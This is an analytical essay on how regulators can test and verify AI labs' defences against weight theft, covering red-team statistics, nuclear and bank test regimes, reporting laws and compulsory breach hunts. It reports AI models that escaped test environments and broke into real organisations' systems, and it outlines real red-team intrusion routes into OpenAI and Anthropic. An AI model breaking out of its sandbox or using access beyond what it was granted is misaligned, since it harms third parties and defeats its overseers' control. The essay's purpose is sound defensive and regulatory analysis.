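A red-team test is an authorised attack on a lab's own systems. The lab or its regulator hires skilled intruders, gives them a goal such as reaching the weights, and records how far they get and whether anyone notices. An auditor can confirm that safeguards are in place without learning whether a thief could get round them, so a red-team test is a more direct way to find out.

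A red team that reaches the weights has proved that a route to them exists and can show the lab where it is. If the team fails, the test shows only that these people found no route in the time they had and under the rules they had agreed to. For example, a team that gets in during week eleven of a twelve-week contract would have reported a failure if the contract had lasted ten weeks, even though the lab's defences were the same.

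A successful break-in doesn't prove that the lab was negligent, because the best testers may get into strong labs as well as weak ones. The following examples use invented success rates and start from the earlier 30 per cent suspicion that a lab is weak. If testers of modest skill get into 20 per cent of weak labs and 2 per cent of strong ones, a success raises the suspicion to 81 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to 26 per cent. If exceptional testers get into 95 per cent of weak labs and 80 per cent of strong ones, a success raises the suspicion only to 34 per cent, but a failure lowers it to 10 per cent.

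A regulator needs to know how skilled the testers were before it can interpret a red-team test, whether or not they broke in. It should also ask how much effort a successful attack took, since a lab that testers can break into in a weekend is worse protected than one that keeps them out for eleven weeks.

### How much ten failures prove

Ten failed attempts in a row sound reassuring. But if each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, ten straight failures would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical convention, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For *n* failures, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

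(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A lab would need to see 59 test attacks fail, with no successes, to rule out a success rate above 5 per cent. That is far more full-scale tests than it is likely to commission. Even a 5 per cent chance is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. A state that made 14 independent attempts at those odds would be slightly more likely than not to get in at least once.

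The table's figures also hold only if the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts by one team are not. A team brings the same skills, tools and habits to each attempt, so it will probably keep overlooking the same things. Suppose a lab has a flaw that only half of all teams know how to exploit, and that those teams succeed in 60 per cent of their attempts while the others never succeed. One team making ten attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of failing every time, almost always because it didn't know how to exploit the flaw. If ten unconnected teams made one attempt each, the chance that all of them would fail is less than 3 per cent.

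Survey statisticians have a rule for this, which they use when they interview several people from the same household. If ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same team, then *n* attempts are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example ρ is about 0.43, so the team's ten attempts are worth about two. Two failures leave open a success rate as high as 78 per cent. Hiring different teams helps, but less than the example suggests, because professional testers often learn from the same courses and use the same tools.

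### What a state has that testers lack

All these figures describe the chance that another attempt like the test would succeed, but a state's attempt may be quite different. When RAND defined its security levels, it roughly estimated the resources of each class of attacker. Routine operations by a leading cyber power are comparable to 100 people with varied skills working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. A top-priority operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Five testers working for twelve weeks put in a little over one person-year, compared with 2,000 person-years for 1,000 people working for two years.

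A state can use some methods that a red team can't. It can recruit an employee, tamper with a supplier's product as Russia did at SolarWinds, or save a software flaw that nobody else knows about for a valuable target. It can also bribe, blackmail and burgle people without its own courts stopping it. Testers need a contract, and a lab can't authorize them to break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to it.

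A regulator can make up for part of this by giving the testers some of what a state would have obtained for itself.

| What a state may have | How a test can imitate it | What the test still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Years to wait for an opening | Give the testers some access on the first day | Weaknesses that appear after the test ends |
| A recruited employee | Lend the testers an ordinary employee's account | Whether staff would accept an approach, and whether colleagues would notice |
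| Access through a supplier | Treat one supplier's product as already compromised | How easy the supplier would really be to compromise |
| A software flaw unknown to defenders | Assume that one important program has failed | Which programs the state can really defeat |
| Freedom from law | Very little, since testers can't bribe or threaten people | Most of what coercion could achieve |

If a red team fails even with these advantages, the result is much more reassuring than a failure that starts from the public internet, because the lab's inner defences held even though the test assumed the outer ones had been breached. But the test's designers have to guess which advantages to give the red team, and they can't include a technique they have never heard of.

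AI may narrow the gap in labour, for attackers as well as testers. An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 describes an exercise in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tried the company's Mythos model on highly secure government systems. An unnamed official said that the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A list of flaws found by a model is therefore weaker evidence than a completed intrusion. Repeated runs of the same model also share its blind spots, so a hundred failed runs could provide only as much evidence as very few independent attempts.

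### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The United States has staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants for decades. Since 2005, federal law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a force-on-force exercise at each plant at least once every three years. A team of mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop them. NRC inspectors evaluate the exercise.

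A nuclear plant knows the date of a security exercise weeks ahead, because it needs a second set of guards to protect the real reactor during the exercise. Advance notice was a more serious problem in the programme that ran through the 1990s, when plants had months to prepare. Congress's auditors reported in 2003 that some plants had used more guards in the exercises than they normally had on duty. Even so, nearly half of those exercises exposed significant weaknesses. A regulator should be especially worried by a failure after months of preparation, and should give much less weight to a pass.

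Defenders can also learn too much about the attack plan before a test. In June 2003 the guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, did much better in a test than computer simulations had predicted. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that two members of the guard force had been allowed to see simulations of the planned attacks beforehand, and called the results tainted and unreliable. A regulator's test of an AI lab would be unreliable for the same reason if a manager warned the night shift to watch one server closely.

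The choice of attackers for the NRC's tests also caused a dispute. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade body hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although the company also supplied the guards at nearly half of the plants. Wackenhut would sometimes be testing its own guards, and it had a commercial interest in how well they did. The 2005 law required the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

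When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the inspectors stay until the plant has put temporary protection in place. The NRC then follows up on the permanent repair and can issue a formal finding. This lets it act on a weakness before terrorists attack the plant, and a similar exercise would let an AI regulator act even if no theft is ever discovered.

But these exercises do not test plants against a foreign state. The NRC bases the attackers' strength on a partly secret description of the force that guards must be able to defeat, which includes trained attackers with inside help. Its rules do not require plant owners to build in protection against attacks by a foreign government or another enemy of the United States, since defending the country is the government's job. AI labs cannot exclude state espionage in this way, so a regulator that borrowed the nuclear model would have to decide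 how much of the defence against states a private company should provide.

### Tests of live banks

Bank tests are a closer comparison because the attacks are digital and the defenders don't know when to expect them. The Bank of England launched its testing scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for similar tests. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to take such a test, usually every three years.

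The process begins with research into who might attack the bank and how they usually work. A separate team of testers then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. Under the EU rules, the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, so the staff who watch for intruders respond as they would to a real attack. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so they can test the next layer of defences.

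The test's scope is broad but concentrates on the bank's critical functions, and TIBER-EU forbids testers to bribe or threaten employees, destroy equipment or endanger important services. These limits are sensible because a test could otherwise stop a country's payments, but they also mean that testers imitating a foreign intelligence service cannot use some of its methods.

If the testers break into a bank, the bank agrees on a plan to fix the weaknesses and its supervisor follows the repairs, but there is no automatic fine. In the EU, the authority attests that the test met the rules, and authorities in other countries can accept that attestation. A bank can receive the attestation even if the testers got in, so a company that advertised one as proof of its security would mislead its customers.

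Banks usually hire the testers themselves. Because they aren't automatically fined when testers break in, they have less reason to choose gentle testers or keep difficult systems out of scope. However, the supervisor then has to press any bank that keeps postponing its repairs. A regulator of AI labs could likewise treat the first successful intrusion as a reason for repairs and an unrepaired route as noncompliance.

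### Estimating how many intrusions go unnoticed

Tests can also show what share of covert intrusions defenders miss, which nobody can work out from real thefts. The testers know how many intrusions they carried out, so the regulator can compare that total with the number the defenders noticed.

Suppose testers carry out 20 covert intrusions and the defenders notice three. The estimated discovery rate is 15 per cent, but with so few tests the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. In the earlier example, a fine imposed only on labs without the required safeguards would have to be $10 billion if the true rate were 15 per cent. Across the whole interval, the required fine ranges from about $4 billion to $47 billion. If the defenders noticed nine of 60 intrusions, the estimate would still be 15 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 7 to 27 per cent.

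The control group can give the testers an account, as in the bank tests, and ask them to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. Because the testers don't have to break in each time, 20 trials become practical. A regulator could run four trials at each of five labs, but the combined figure would hide a lab that noticed nothing, and four trials per lab would be too few to compare the labs. The trials should use different people and methods, or they won't be independent, just as repeated attacks by one team aren't.

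The regulator must decide in advance what counts as noticing an attack. An alert that an analyst dismisses should not count, because defenders can look at signs of a break-in without recognizing it. The Justice Department, for example, examined its SolarWinds server early on but did not uncover the Russian operation. A reasonable rule would count a trial as noticed only if the defenders concluded that someone had broken in and began to respond before anyone told them about the test.

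The published evidence from covert tests is not encouraging. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests federal agencies without notice by imitating a long operation by a hostile state. In early 2023 its team broke into an unnamed agency, moved through its network and reached a connected outside organisation. The agency's defenders did not detect the team during the first phase of the test, which lasted about five months.

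A few trusted officials at the agency knew about the test. The CISA team promptly told them about the unpatched server it had used, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not thoroughly investigate the affected machines. After the covert phase, the team worked with the defenders on what they had missed. It found that the defenders had not collected and analysed their logs well enough, that responsibility was split between separate teams, and that they relied too much on recognising tools and behaviour already known to be malicious.

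In a 2022 test at a large infrastructure organisation, which CISA described as having a mature approach to security, the defenders also failed to detect the team's activity, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. CISA chose to publish these cases because other organisations could learn from them, so they probably aren't typical, but they show that a competent organisation can miss a long intrusion completely.

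In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed what was in effect an accidental covert test. Its models had been given a fictional hacking exercise but broke into three real organisations instead. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three said they had not previously detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Two cases prove very little, since two missed intrusions are compatible with a discovery rate as high as 78 per cent. But Anthropic could contact the organisations only because it had found the intrusions in its own records, and a spy's victim cannot count on the attacker to tell it about a break-in.

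### Why states may be noticed less often

The discovery rate in red-team tests is probably higher than it would be against a skilled state. Testers with twelve weeks have to hurry, which makes them easier to detect, and they often use well-known tools that security software recognises. A state can wait for weeks between steps, write its own tools, and use an employee whose normal access doesn't raise suspicion. Defenders who know that a test is due this year may also be more alert than usual, even if they don't know the date.

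A real theft can also be easier to discover than a simulated one. A state that stays for years gives defenders more chances to notice it, and one that copies real weights has to move a very large amount of data, which a test may skip. Tests also measure only what the defenders notice while the testers are there. In the Volt Typhoon case, the FBI told the utility in Littleton about the intruders, and an intelligence service that knew about a theft from a lab might do the same. If a lab noticed 15 per cent of intrusions and outsiders discovered 10 per cent of the rest, the overall discovery rate would be about 24 per cent.

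Nobody yet knows how large these corrections should be. If defenders noticed state attackers a third as often as they notice testers, a measured detection rate of 15 per cent would mean a true rate of 5 per cent, the figure in the earlier worked example, but "a third" is a guess. It seems safest to treat the test result as a rough upper limit on the lab's own ability to notice a skilled spy. A very low result is useful without any correction, because a lab that notices only one in 20 easy intrusions has poor detection.

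### Outside tests of OpenAI and Anthropic

AI labs already test their own security. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes continuous assessments of its corporate, cloud and production systems. But The Indian Express reported that three people familiar with the company had told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it now reviews them regularly. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because labs choose their own tests and keep most of the results private.

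The security companies Hacktron and Cathedral tested these labs from outside in 2026. They were loosely invited, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems, but neither company was following a regulator's plan.

| | Hacktron AI at OpenAI, July | Cathedral at Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 72 hours | Several unsuccessful days, then under 12 hours |
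| Reported cost | Under $3,000 in AI use | Not given in the press accounts |
| What the testers reached | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and internal code | Meeting transcripts, pay and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models |
| What the lab noticed | No alarm before the report, in Hacktron's timeline | Some of the activity before the report, according to Anthropic |
| Access to weights | None reported | None reported |

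Hacktron's attack began at OpenAI's public help forum, which an outside company hosts. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the three researchers had control of the forum early on 25 July and sent OpenAI a report within hours. That afternoon they entered employees' accounts, proposed a harmless change to the company's internal code, and then stopped. The proposal proved their access without requiring them to read anything sensitive. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report.

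The 72 hours don't include the team's earlier research on leading AI companies, which began a few months before. The $3,000 reported by Infobae covers the AI models but not the researchers' time. Even so, Hacktron's three researchers worked on roughly the scale of RAND's second-lowest class of attacker, which is one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. At $3,000 each, the AI for 59 similar attempts would cost at most $177,000, so computing costs need not stop a regulator from commissioning many more tests.

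OpenAI paid Hacktron a $6,500 bounty. It asked Hacktron to make clear that its programme had explicitly excluded the forum, and that the payment was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for the actions against the forum's host. The exclusion was reasonable because the systems belonged to someone else. But researchers who followed the rules could not have completed this attack, and OpenAI might have gone on believing that its employees' accounts were safe.

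The test at Anthropic shows the effect of scope even more clearly. Cathedral spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's own software before it turned to business programs from other companies, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, which cites an Anthropic representative. Its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours. If the rules had limited Cathedral to Anthropic's own software, it would have reported that it couldn't get in, even though another route was open.

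Anthropic says the testers reached a limited set of sales, personnel and computing systems, but no source code or weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic's statement to the *Washington Post* that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, and that it found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses.

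The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum, in line with normal practice. Each has a financial interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

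Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s request. Infobae reports that he thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. His view deserves more weight than either company's because he has less at stake, though he too was reviewing Cathedral's own account. An unnamed Trump administration official suggested that if such a new company could get in, Chinese hackers might soon do the same. That inference is fair for Anthropic's sales and personnel systems but much less certain for its weights.

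A regulator can't tell from either case whether the weights were safe. Hacktron stopped on purpose, and OpenAI says that the code store it reached doesn't contain them. Cathedral reached messages about Anthropic's models but has not claimed that it tried to reach the models themselves. A spy with the same access would have continued from there, and could have used the messages and code to learn who works with the weights and where the lab keeps them. To find out how far a spy could get, a regulator would have to let testers continue under supervision from where Hacktron and Cathedral stopped, with a dummy file as the target.

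Anthropic's claim to have noticed "some" of Cathedral's activity is also hard to use to estimate the discovery rate. Cathedral had already read internal material, and outsiders don't know which of its actions set off an alert, or when. The testers' records could answer this, but Anthropic and Cathedral currently disagree about what those records contain. A regulator could avoid such disputes by requiring testers to log every action and send the log to an independent referee during the test.

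Repairs also need testing. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, a company that sells security testing, credited Anthropic for its monitoring but told TechRadar that the real measure was independent verification that the routes were closed. The same team could check those routes on a second visit, but a different team would be more likely to find new ones.

Anthropic informed federal officials about Cathedral's findings, according to Anadolu Agency's *Birkaç aylık şirketin, Anthropic'in iç verilerine 12 saatten kısa sürede sızdığı bildirildi*. The public learned about them on 26 October, when the *Post* reported on a draft of Cathedral's report, some weeks after Cathedral had told Anthropic. Hacktron published its own account on 13 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's fix. Cathedral and Hacktron sell security and gain customers by describing what they broke into, whereas a lab that finds a real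 intruder has several reasons to tell nobody.

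## Can mandatory reporting bring hidden breaches to light?

A reporting law requires a lab to disclose what it knows, so the law can't reveal a theft that the lab never noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that states steal weights from labs 100 times, and that the labs notice 15 of the thefts and voluntarily report five to the government. A law that every lab obeyed would triple the government's count to 15, but the other 85 thefts would stay hidden unless an outsider found them.

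A recent case illustrates a limit of mandatory reporting, although it did not involve stolen weights. Outside researchers found about 18,000 messages on a little-known German wiki, posted by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said that developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought a reporting standard would not be enough because companies can't disclose what they can't see.

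Most current laws fall short even of getting labs to report what they already know. A well-designed law might do that and also give labs a reason to look for breaches they haven't found.

### Which thefts a lab must report

Suppose an intelligence service copies a lab's weights and uses the model to sort intercepted messages. Months later, the lab's staff find clear evidence of the copying. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed. Does the lab have to tell the government?

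California's mandatory reporting law does not bring hidden breaches to light. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", but under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion of property damage, but only once the harm has happened. A lab could therefore know that its best model had been stolen and not have to report the theft to California. Even if the thief later used the copy to hurt someone, the lab would have to learn of the injury and connect it to a model running in secret on another country's computers to know that it had to report.

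New York's law has the same gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's condition word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier text, also published by the New York State Senate, covered the theft of weights whenever it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the amended law dropped that test. A theft by a hostile state might well have met it without any injury.

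The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to covering silent theft. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights. It refers to breaches that the model's "involvement" led to. A lawyer could argue that this excludes a spy simply copying the file, but the mention of exfiltration makes that reading strained. The code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its harm.

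The broadest American reporting rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. Congress passed the act in 2022 and left the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). The final text is not public, but The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a rule that requires companies to report any substantial loss of confidentiality and covers all but small companies in 16 sectors, including information technology. The rule would probably cover the large AI labs, and the theft of a flagship model would very likely count as a substantial loss.

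A bill in Congress would count any unauthorised access to an AI developer's model weights as an incident, even if nobody is killed or injured. Its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) copies much of California's definition but leaves out the words about death and injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours.

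| Rule | Must the lab report a silent theft? | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, unless death or injury results | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No, unless death or injury results | 72 hours after the lab determines or reasonably believes it happened | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Probably | 5 days after the lab becomes aware | Voluntary |
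| CIRCIA rule | Probably, if it covers the lab | 72 hours after the lab reasonably believes it happened | Under White House review |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours | A bill |

When a reporting deadline starts running matters almost as much as how long it is. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab can put off reporting for a long time if its investigators never reach a conclusion. New York's 72 hours can also begin when the lab learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an investigation unfinished.

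First reports are often wrong. Fireworks AI, for example, changed its account of a break-in a month later. The proposed CIRCIA rule would require companies to send supplemental reports when they learn more. In California and New York, a developer "may" amend its report, so one that reported an intrusion with no loss of weights could choose not to disclose later evidence that the weights were also stolen.

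In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages and took details of GPT-4. He took no weights and injured nobody, so none of the laws written for AI would clearly have applied to the breach. CIRCIA might have applied if those details were sensitive enough. A regulator trying to protect weights would still want to hear about that kind of intrusion.

### Why a lab might prefer not to know

Removing the injury condition would be easy. A harder problem is that a duty to report breaches that carry heavy penalties gives companies a reason not to detect them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyses this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Closer monitoring deters some crimes, which lowers the company's expected penalty, but it also exposes more of the crimes that still occur, which raises it. If the second effect is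 larger, the company does better by monitoring less, and a higher fine strengthens its incentive to do so.

A lab could face the same choice over a new logging system. In the earlier example, a weak lab had a 20 per cent chance of theft each year, 5 per cent of thefts were discovered, and the fine was $30 billion. Suppose the logging system cuts the chance of theft to 16 per cent and doubles the share discovered to 10 per cent. The chance of a discovered theft rises from 1 per cent a year to 1.6 per cent, and the average yearly penalty rises from $300 million to $480 million. The lab would pay, on average, $180 million a year more in fines after improving its security, on top of the cost of the system, and doubling the fine would double that increase.

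The companies Arlen describes could sometimes profit from their employees' crimes, but a lab loses when a spy steals its weights. The lab therefore has its own reasons to look for thefts, such as protecting its lead over competitors and preventing another theft. These reasons are strongest while an intruder is still in its systems. They are weaker if the theft happened two years ago and the lab has since replaced the model, because an investigation can't recover the stolen copy. An executive could gain little from investigating an odd transfer from that period and might have to report what the investigation found.

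### A smaller penalty for a lab that reports

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a reduced fine can persuade offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. In Becker's model, an offender who keeps quiet pays *pf* on average, where *p* is the chance of a fine and *f* is its size. If the regulator charges slightly less than *pf* to those who report themselves, every offender does better by reporting. Offenders still pay almost the same on average as before, so the offence is no more attractive, and the regulator no longer has to investigate those who have come forward. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit from replacing a small chance of a large fine with a certain but modest one.

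Suppose that a lab has found a theft, that outsiders would discover 2 per cent of the thefts labs hide, and that the fine is $30 billion. Staying silent costs the lab an average of

0.02 × $30 billion = $600 million

so it will report only if reporting costs less than $600 million. That figure has to include everything the lab would lose by reporting, and the reduced penalty is only one part. If customers would leave and investors would sue, at a total cost of $500 million, the regulator could charge at most $100 million. If those losses came to $700 million, the lab would stay silent even if the regulator forgave it completely.

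This is an argument for confidential reports. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymous totals. Confidentiality would make reporting less damaging for labs, but it would also keep customers from learning about a theft they might care about. A lab also could not count on confidentiality if a report led to a court case.

The regulator also has to guess *p*. If outsiders would discover only 0.5% of hidden thefts, the expected cost of silence is $150 million, so a lab offered a reduced penalty of $500 million would not report a theft. The regulator would receive no reports and could not tell whether labs were hiding thefts or none had occurred.

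### Why the discount doesn't make a lab search

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done, as a speeding driver does. But a lab doesn't know that a spy copied its weights unless it looks, and a lower penalty for reporting a theft gives it little reason to look.

Suppose a weak lab has a 20 per cent chance of theft each year. If it never searches, it faces expected fines of $600 million per theft, or $120 million a year. That is less than the $300 million a year the safeguards cost, so this fine would no longer give the lab a financial reason to adopt them, but the reasoning about searches is the same at any fine. A yearly search costs $20 million and finds half of all thefts, which the lab then reports. If the penalty for a reported theft is just under $600 million, finding one saves the lab almost nothing, far too little to cover the search.

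On these numbers, a search finds one theft every ten years on average, and the lab spends $200 million on searching over that time. The lab would otherwise expect to pay $600 million, so searching and reporting saves it money only if the penalty and every other cost of reporting total less than $400 million.

The regulator could go further and forgive reported thefts entirely. If reporting had no other costs, the lab's yearly cost would fall from $120 million to $80 million, made up of $20 million for the search and $60 million in expected fines for the thefts it missed. The lab would search willingly, but it would also have less reason to prevent thefts. The regulator can limit this problem by still penalizing the lab for any missing safeguards that let the theft happen.

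In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico studied the same problem in firms that avoid checking their own pollution for fear of how regulators will use the results. They concluded that the fine should depend on how hard the firm looked for violations. If the regulator can't observe that, it can use other signs, such as whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether it fixed the problem.

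The Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and repairs it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though it may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. If it found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, it gets 75 per cent off the punitive part. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under this policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. The discount seems to work best for firms that expect someone else to find the problem, and an AI lab has much less reason to expect this when a spy has stolen its weights.

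### Companies often keep quiet about attacks they know of

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery when the company had disclosed the attack, and by about 3.6 per cent when it had not. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that companies disclose an attack only when investors already put the chance that one has happened at about 40 per cent.

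Some of the larger fall may reflect investors punishing the concealment rather than the severity of the attack. The study also could not include attacks that nobody ever revealed. But its estimate of when managers disclose attacks is discouraging for weight theft, because investors have little reason to suspect a theft that left no visible damage. The data also predate the end of 2023, when publicly traded American companies first had to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. Managers can still delay disclosure by taking longer to make that decision.

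For a lab worth $1 trillion, a fall of 0.7 per cent would be $7 billion, more than ten times the $600 million at which silence becomes cheaper than reporting in the example above. Shareholders' losses are not the same as the company's, and the theft of one model might move the share price much more or much less than an ordinary data breach does. But executives paid in shares would lose money too, and a public report could easily cost them more than the risk of being caught hiding the theft.

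Police were once able to count the ransomware victims who had not reported an attack. In 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and watched it for about seven months. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported the problem to law enforcement. The rest also knew they had been attacked, because the gang had asked them for money. A legal duty to report, with a real penalty, would presumably lead more such victims to come forward.

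### What aviation learned from near misses

Pilots report their own mistakes in large numbers through a system that grew out of a 1974 crash. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread their instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard the warning.

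The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme to collect reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. If the FAA separately finds out about a violation, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and been the pilot's first in five years. The system has received more than two million reports.

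AI labs could send similar reports about failed intrusions, suspicious transfers they could not explain, or copies of the weights left in the wrong place. A neutral body would remove the lab's name and describe the technique to the other labs, which could check their own records for it. The body might also see the significance of an odd login that meant little to one lab's staff, because two other labs had reported the same one. In November 2026 CISA changed its voluntary incident form to describe attackers' methods in a standard vocabulary, so that it can connect incidents that look unrelated.

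Aviation has advantages for near-miss reporting that AI labs lack. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading labs, so an employee reading an anonymous report might guess where it came from. A pilot usually knows that he flew at the wrong altitude, while a lab may never discover that its weights were stolen. And because airliners crash in public, investigators eventually learn about many of the hazards nobody reported. A regulator also can't use the number of near-miss reports to measure safety. If reports doubled in the system's first year, attacks might have doubled, or engineers might have started to trust the system.

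### Making the search itself compulsory

A regulator can avoid much of Arlen's problem by requiring labs to search for breaches and treating failure to search as noncompliance. A lab then can't escape a penalty by remaining ignorant.

This is also much cheaper to enforce than a penalty for theft, because a search leaves records that an auditor can inspect. Suppose that auditors fault 90 per cent of labs that skip the $20 million yearly search and wrongly fault 5 per cent of those that carry it out. By the earlier rule for audits, the penalty per finding has to be

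$20 million ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = about $24 million

That is less than a thousandth of the $30 billion fine, but more than the $1 million maximum under SB 53 or the $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

A duty to search for breaches would first have to require developers to keep the evidence. State intruders have stayed hidden in some networks for five years, so five years is a reasonable minimum for the records that matter most, such as who read the weights and which large files left the network. SB 53 already makes developers keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but it does not cover access logs. CISA's 2024 proposal for the CIRCIA rule would make companies keep data about an incident for two years after reporting it, but that would not preserve logs they deleted before they knew of the incident.

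The lab would have to hunt for intruders at regular intervals, perhaps twice a year, without waiting for an alarm. The hunting team would assume that someone is already inside and look for traces, such as an administrator account that nobody can explain. The regulator should require a signed report after each hunt, even when the team finds nothing. An executive who has to sign "we searched these records and found no evidence of theft" will want to know which records the team left out, and a false statement would give the regulator specific grounds for a penalty.

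A lab should also look back through its records whenever another lab discovers an intrusion, since the same attacker may have used the same method on both. Evidence from accounting suggests that a forced second look can reveal a lot. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) compared the frauds that then came to light at Andersen's former clients with those at other companies. They estimated that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered. This is an upper limit, because some frauds probably went undetected even under the extra scrutiny.

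### Anthropic's look-back

Anthropic carried out a search of this kind in July 2026, though it was looking for break-ins by its own models rather than stolen weights. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It examined 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found the three cases, described earlier, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. The oldest dated from April. Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, said it was also investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

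The evidence had been in the records for months, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. No one required Anthropic to review them in July. It did so because a competitor had published an embarrassing discovery, which is a good reason for a regulator to require such reviews regularly.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of test runs that the search had left out. They included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it described in a September assessment of all four incidents (Anthropic, 2026). This search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million,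 which an AI model then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

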